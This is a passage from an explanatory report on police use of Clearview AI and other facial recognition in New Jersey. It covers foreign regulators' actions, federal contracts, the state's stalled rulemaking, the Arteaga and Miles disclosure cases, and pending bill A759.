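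Vermont's failure suggests that New Jersey might have been better placed to sue. Vermont law strictly limits police use of biometric data, and no agency there appeared in the leaked table. Because the state had kept Clearview out, it could not show that the company did business there. In New Jersey, Clearview had signed up police and invoiced at least one township. The state's lawyers could have cited this as evidence that it did business there, though they would still have had to prove a violation.

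A state that sues Clearview can also face questions about its own use of facial recognition. When Vermont sued, Clearview demanded records of state agencies' use of the technology. The attorney general's office called the records irrelevant, but the judge replied in Vermont Superior Court's *State v. Clearview AI* that the earlier ruling had not settled the merits and that agencies' use of similar technology might matter. New Jersey could have expected the same demand if it had sued, since its State Police had their own facial recognition system. A state can both restrict its police and sue the company, and one that restricts its police first can more easily criticise the company that supplies them. New Jersey's attorney general went no further against Clearview than joining other states in opposing the class settlement.

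### Regulators abroad

Canada's privacy commissioners investigated both Clearview and the police. In March 2020 Ekeland told Congress that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police was Clearview's only paying foreign client. Clearview left the Canadian market that July, during the commissioners' investigation. In February 2021 the commissioners found that Clearview had unlawfully collected images of Canadians' faces without consent, and rejected its defence that the photos were public. They told it to delete the images, but Clearview disputed that Canadian law applied to it, and the federal commissioner could not fine it. In June the federal commissioner found that the Mounted Police had also broken the law by using the app.

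European regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview. France, Italy and Greece fined the company under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it refused to pay the French penalty of about $20 million, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). Sweden fined its own police more than $300,000 for using the product, and a domestic police authority cannot avoid a fine by staying outside the country.

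Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides have since fought over jurisdiction, the issue on which Vermont lost. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview. A higher tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025, finding that the company's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that serving foreign police did not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

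*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes an argument by the campaign group Privacy International that only governments can claim state immunity, and that a private company does not gain it by selling to them. Clearview told the court that an order to delete UK residents' data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The company presumably cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to UK residents.

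### Clearview's American business in 2026

Clearview remained in its main market, law enforcement, despite these actions. Ton-That claimed in March 2021 that 3,100 police agencies had used the app, about one in six of the roughly 18,000 in the United States. His figure may have included agencies that only tried it, and there is no good public count of police users since then.

Federal contracts with Clearview have grown. ICE signed one for $224,000 in August 2020, when it said that it did not routinely use facial recognition for civil immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* later found that the agency had spent nearly $4 million, partly to investigate assaults on its officers. ID Tech Wire (2026) put ICE's contract at $9.2 million, which may include money the agency has not yet spent.

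Customs and Border Protection began using Clearview with a pilot and small orders for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane, Washington, and Yuma, Arizona, in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*, a February 2026 contract extended access to the agency's National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units for what the agency calls "tactical targeting". This use is broader than identifying a suspect in a single crime, which Clearview had emphasised in 2020. The FBI, the Army and the US Marshals Service have also had contracts. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs uses the app to look for missing people.

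In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and the border agency, removed its 2023 directive on facial recognition from its website. A federal privacy board's staff said the department had not clarified the directive's status, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

Clearview's product may soon automate research that the company left to investigators in 2020. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, described a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates.

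## Police face searches in New Jersey after the order

### The February 2020 hearing

In early February 2020 a committee of the New Jersey Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, held a hearing on a bill sponsored by Herb Conaway and the committee's chairman, Andrew Zwicker. The bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 1210* (2020), would have required a public hearing before a police agency used facial recognition, or within 60 days if the agency already did. Officials would have had to state their goals and hold a second hearing five years later to check whether they had met them. The bill did not require anybody's approval, so police could have started searching soon after the hearing even if every resident objected.

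Several witnesses wanted a ban instead. Nelson reported that Helen Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, said using the technology to identify people in public was "not compatible with a free society". The ACLU-NJ also preferred a ban, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Is facial recognition technology worth the privacy trade off*. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Drexel University, warned that the bill might push police towards more advanced tools that its definition of facial recognition didn't cover.

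Drake Jamali, speaking for the Security Industry Association, which represents some facial recognition companies, said a ban would go too far because police used the technology in child exploitation, human trafficking, robbery and drug cases. He conceded that there were problems with transparency and said the industry was open to regulation.

Nobody at the hearing had good figures on New Jersey police's use of face searches. Conaway said lawmakers could not judge whether the technology was necessary or ethical without knowing how police used it and how much it helped them, according to New Jersey Assembly Democrats' *Assembly Committee Discussed Measure Monday, Heard Expert Testimony*. Christine Hoffman, deputy director of the state's Division of Criminal Justice, gave early results from a survey of police departments. Most of the counties that had replied were just trying the technology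 out, and in many cases officers had only searched for their own faces. She would not call this "extensive use". Her account is hard to reconcile with the disputed figure for the Bergen County Sheriff's Office in the leaked table, and a survey of departments was likely to miss free trials that chiefs did not know about.

Stephan Finkel, the attorney general's director of legislative affairs, told the committee that the office was writing rules on when police could use facial recognition, how to train officers and how to store the data. New Jersey 101.5 reported that the rules would take the form of a directive. The committee did not vote on the bill. LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A5616* (2025) includes a later Senate bill with the same title, S364, but the hearing requirement never became law.

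### The 2022 consultation

Nearly two years after the order, New Jersey still had no directive on police use of facial recognition. On 14 January 2022, Andrew Bruck, the acting attorney general, invited the public to comment on how the state should regulate it. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Acting AG Bruck Seeks Public Input* (2022) said the aim was a statewide policy and set a deadline of 11 March for comments.

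The office was already considering fairly detailed rules, many of which can be reconstructed from the reply by the Policing Project (2022), a group at New York University School of Law that works on public oversight of the police. They included limits on using the technology for surveillance, a ban on arrests based on a match alone, and a requirement to give search results to the accused. The office also asked whether a false positive rate of 3 in 1,000 would be acceptable, and whether vendors should have to certify that rate on the same set of photos the police would search.

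That last idea addressed a weakness of software that always lists the closest faces, however poor the match. If the limit meant that no more than 3 in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the database could return a wrong face, the software would have to reject weak matches. Clearview's accuracy figures did not cover this kind of error.

The ACLU-NJ and 25 partner organisations replied that police should not use the technology at all. Their *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey* (2022) called rules for its use "at best a form of harm reduction". They objected partly because many algorithms produced more false matches for people of African, Asian and Native American descent, and human review did not reliably catch the mistakes. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept that two faces matched if they were told that a computer had matched them. Officers also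 edited photos to get a result, for instance by pasting in open eyes. A New York detective who thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a picture of Harrelson.

The coalition also argued that police could use even perfectly accurate software to learn who attended a protest or visited a clinic, and that people who knew this might stay away. Searches of mugshots would most affect people whom police already arrest disproportionately.

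The coalition cited a wrongful arrest in New Jersey. Nijeer Parks, who lived in Paterson, spent ten days in jail on a shoplifting charge after a face search pointed to him. He had been 30 miles away when the shoplifting took place.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) also called for a ban, mainly on the grounds that the attorney general could not enforce a less strict rule. The state had about 577 police agencies, and individual officers could open free accounts that their departments would struggle to detect. EPIC thought officers could evade even a rule against arrests based only on a match through what lawyers call parallel construction, using the search to find a suspect and then presenting other evidence as if it had led them there.

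An office that cannot find secret accounts would have trouble enforcing a ban too, as Alameda did in California. Still, EPIC was right that a ban is simpler to enforce, because any search an auditor finds in an officer's records is a violation, whether or not the officer had enough other evidence. EPIC also wanted to stop officers from asking police in other states to run searches for them, a point it made in a footnote but that proved important in New Jersey.

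The Policing Project recommended a limited pilot. A single state agency would run all the searches, with reviewers separate from the investigating officers. Police would need a court order and could search only in serious felony cases such as murder, rape and child kidnapping, which would have ruled out the shoplifting case against Parks. The state would record how often police searched, for which crimes and with what result, then decide whether the benefits justified continuing. It would also test the whole process, including the human reviewers, on the kind of images police actually use, which NIST does not do.

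This proposal was the most useful of the three for an office that said it wanted to balance benefits against harms, because it would have produced the evidence missing from the 2020 hearing. It also partly addressed EPIC's concerns, since the attorney general would have supervised one agency instead of 577. But it would not have satisfied the ACLU-NJ, which objected to surveillance regardless of a trial's results.

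### What became of the review and the halt

The office adopted none of these proposals. In August 2024 a spokesman for Matt Platkin, then attorney general, said the office had taken no action since asking for comments and did not track how many agencies used facial recognition, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use of facial recognition technology*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* reported that the state still had no rules in June 2026.

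There is no sign of published findings from the review that followed Grewal's order, or of a final policy. The full results of the 2020 survey do not seem to be public either.

The halt on Clearview had no end date, and no attorney general has publicly lifted it, so it probably remains formally in force, though the attorney general's office has not recently confirmed this. Its practical effect is unknown because the office does not track facial recognition use and cannot say whether officers are complying. Some officers joined the police years after county prosecutors passed on the instruction and may never have heard of it.

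One town went further on its own. Teaneck, in Bergen County, banned its police from using facial recognition in February 2021.

### State v. Arteaga

With no statewide rules, courts began to decide what police and prosecutors must reveal about a face search. The first important case came from an armed robbery on 29 November 2019 in West New York, a town in New Jersey. A man pistol-whipped an employee at a money-transfer and phone-repair shop and escaped with $8,950.

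Detectives first sent a still from the surveillance footage to a State Police intelligence centre. Its face search produced no match, but the investigator offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the raw footage to the NYPD. An officer in its facial identification section chose a still, searched the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". New Jersey detectives put his photo among five others and showed them to the employee and to the shop's manager, who had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the man earlier. Both picked Arteaga.

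Arteaga said he had been visiting relatives in Westchester County, New York, that day. His lawyers asked for 13 items in discovery, the material that prosecutors must give the defence before trial. They asked which software the NYPD had used, what its error rates were, who had run the search and whether that person had edited the image. They also asked for the software's source code.

Prosecutors supplied two of the items, including the top candidates and their scores. The trial judge denied the request for the other eleven. She reasoned that the NYPD's material was outside the prosecutors' control, and that the witnesses, not the software, had provided the grounds for arrest.

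In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division reversed that decision and granted the defence all eleven. They accepted that the witnesses' identifications were admissible, but did not accept that this made the search irrelevant. If the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would not have seen the real robber's photo and could not have chosen him. The other candidates might also have included a plausible suspect whom police had never investigated.

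The judges also treated the NYPD as part of the prosecution team, because it had run the search at New Jersey's request. Prosecutors had already obtained two items from the NYPD and did not argue that they couldn't get the rest. They said only that Arteaga should subpoena the NYPD himself, but the judges made the prosecutors responsible for getting the remaining items.

Arteaga never received the material. Prosecutors now said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state, outside the court's reach. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty and was released in November 2023, telling New Jersey Monitor that he had taken the plea to get home to his children. The plea ended the case before any judge had to decide what should happen when prosecutors use another state's search and then cannot explain it. Tamar Lerer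 of the state public defender's office said that other defendants were getting the same refusal.

#### Can New Jersey control a search run in New York?

New Jersey's attorney general has no authority over the NYPD, so Grewal's order could not stop its officers from using Clearview. He could have told New Jersey officers not to ask other forces for Clearview searches and not to act on the results, as EPIC later proposed for all face searches. Neither instruction appears in his office's published description of the order. A detective who strictly obeyed the order might therefore have thought it was acceptable to email a photo to a colleague in the NYPD for a Clearview search.

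This was a realistic possibility because the NYPD had used Clearview, but there is no evidence that it did so in Arteaga's case. The photo it offered was a mugshot from its own system, and the search took place in December 2019, before the order.

The case also shows a problem with the Policing Project's plan for a single state agency. New Jersey already had a state unit that could run face searches, but when that unit found no match, the detectives sought one elsewhere.

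Courts have more power over an out-of-state search, though they cannot easily make the NYPD disclose its files. If prosecutors fail to produce what a judge has ordered, the judge can impose a penalty, such as excluding evidence, so New Jersey's prosecutors have a reason to get the other force's cooperation before they rely on its search.

### State v. Miles

The second case began on the night of 5 June 2021, when somebody shot Ahmad McPherson dead on a street in Jersey City. The next day police showed an informant footage recorded about two blocks away, a few minutes before officers responded to the shots. The informant had not seen the shooting but recognised two men, known to them as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave police their Instagram usernames.

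An officer saved Fat Daddy's profile picture and ran it through a facial recognition system belonging to a New Jersey and New York anti-drug task force. The search produced several candidates, including Tybear Miles. The officer called this "a positive match" in a report. The informant later confirmed from a mugshot that Miles was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend also identified him in images taken about 90 minutes before the shooting.

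In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court stressed that this proved little. No witness identified Miles as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting. A bystander had handed police a note saying that the killer's surname was Collins.

The search was in one respect the reverse of a Clearview search, because police compared a single photo from social media with official pictures. But it shows how easily police could find another system. Jersey City had told Nelson in February 2020 that its police did not use facial recognition. Sixteen months later, one of its officers could load a photo into the task force's system. The department may have started using facial recognition in the meantime, or its spokesperson may not have counted a system it didn't own.

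The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. They produced four pages, which appeared to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten results in one, and images of him took the first five places in the other. (The opinion later describes those five images as showing other people, apparently by mistake.) The State Police had no record of a request in the case, and the public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

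#### What prosecutors must now disclose

On 24 June 2026 the court ruled unanimously that prosecutors had to tell Miles the software's name, maker and version, its known error rates, which database it searched and who ran it. They also had to explain how police used the software by handing over the original photo, any edited copies and the matches.

Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not mention it at trial, and that the informant alone would have led them to Miles. The court replied that police had chosen to use the technology and that Miles could examine that choice in his defence. He could use information about the search to question the officers' competence, challenge the identifications or point to another suspect.

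The attorney general's office had accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic facts about a search, such as the photo police entered and the matches they got. It opposed wider access to the software's "inner workings" unless a defendant showed a strong need. The dispute was therefore largely about the software, and each side won part of it. Miles will learn which product police used and how well it performs, but he will not automatically get its source code or other trade secrets.

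To get those, a defendant must go through a two-step test that a lower court set out in a 2021 case about DNA software. Prosecutors must first show good reason to keep the information confidential. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. Judges consider how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether they can protect the company's secrets, for example by limiting who may see the code. Miles's lawyer had offered no such expert and told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be. Miles can ask again once he knows what software police used.

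The ruling narrows *Arteaga* by rejecting its 13 items as a checklist for every case. The appellate judges had ordered prosecutors to disclose the source code to Arteaga because his expert explained why the defence needed it. The trial judge in Miles's case was wrong to order the same disclosure without asking whether Miles needed it. But the ruling strengthens defendants' position on the basic facts, because the state's highest court has now said that such information will "in most cases" be the minimum for a fair trial.

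Dillon Reisman of the ACLU-NJ called the New Jersey Supreme Court's disclosure ruling "a major victory for civil liberties" (Knapp, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*). Dan Prochilo, a spokesman for Attorney General Jennifer Davenport, also welcomed the ruling, because it did not entitle every defendant to proprietary information.

Reisman also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that outsiders did not know which agency was ultimately responsible for the task force's system. Prosecutors may therefore again say they cannot get the information. The New Jersey Supreme Court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if that happens, so the question Arteaga's guilty plea left open is still unanswered. The ruling also gives little protection to people whom police stop or arrest by mistake and release before trial. EPIC pointed out in 2022 that disclosure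 at the trial stage would not have spared Parks his ten days in jail.

### Bill A759

The New Jersey Legislature's bill *Assembly, No. 759* (2026) would give the attorney general six months to report on the accuracy of available facial recognition technology, summarise how police across the state use it and recommend a statewide policy. The attorney general's office told the Assembly in February 2020 that it was doing similar work.

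The bill would not require the attorney general to adopt the policy, or set any limits on searches in the meantime. It calls for a summary of police use "for the purpose of generating police reports", which, read literally, might exclude searches that only produce investigative leads. The phrase is probably a drafting error, perhaps copied from a related bill on reports written by AI.

An identical proposal, A5616, went to committee in May 2025 but never received a vote (Open States, *A 5616*, 2025). Al Abdelaziz, Verlina Reynolds-Jackson and Ellen Park reintroduced it in January 2026 as A759, which went to the Assembly's public safety committee. The committee discussed it in October, apparently on the 19th, the date of the meeting that *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) previewed. Its chairman, Joe Danielson, said the state needed to help police use the technology while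 protecting privacy and public trust (Janoski, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, 2026). No vote had been reported by early November, and the bill has not become law.
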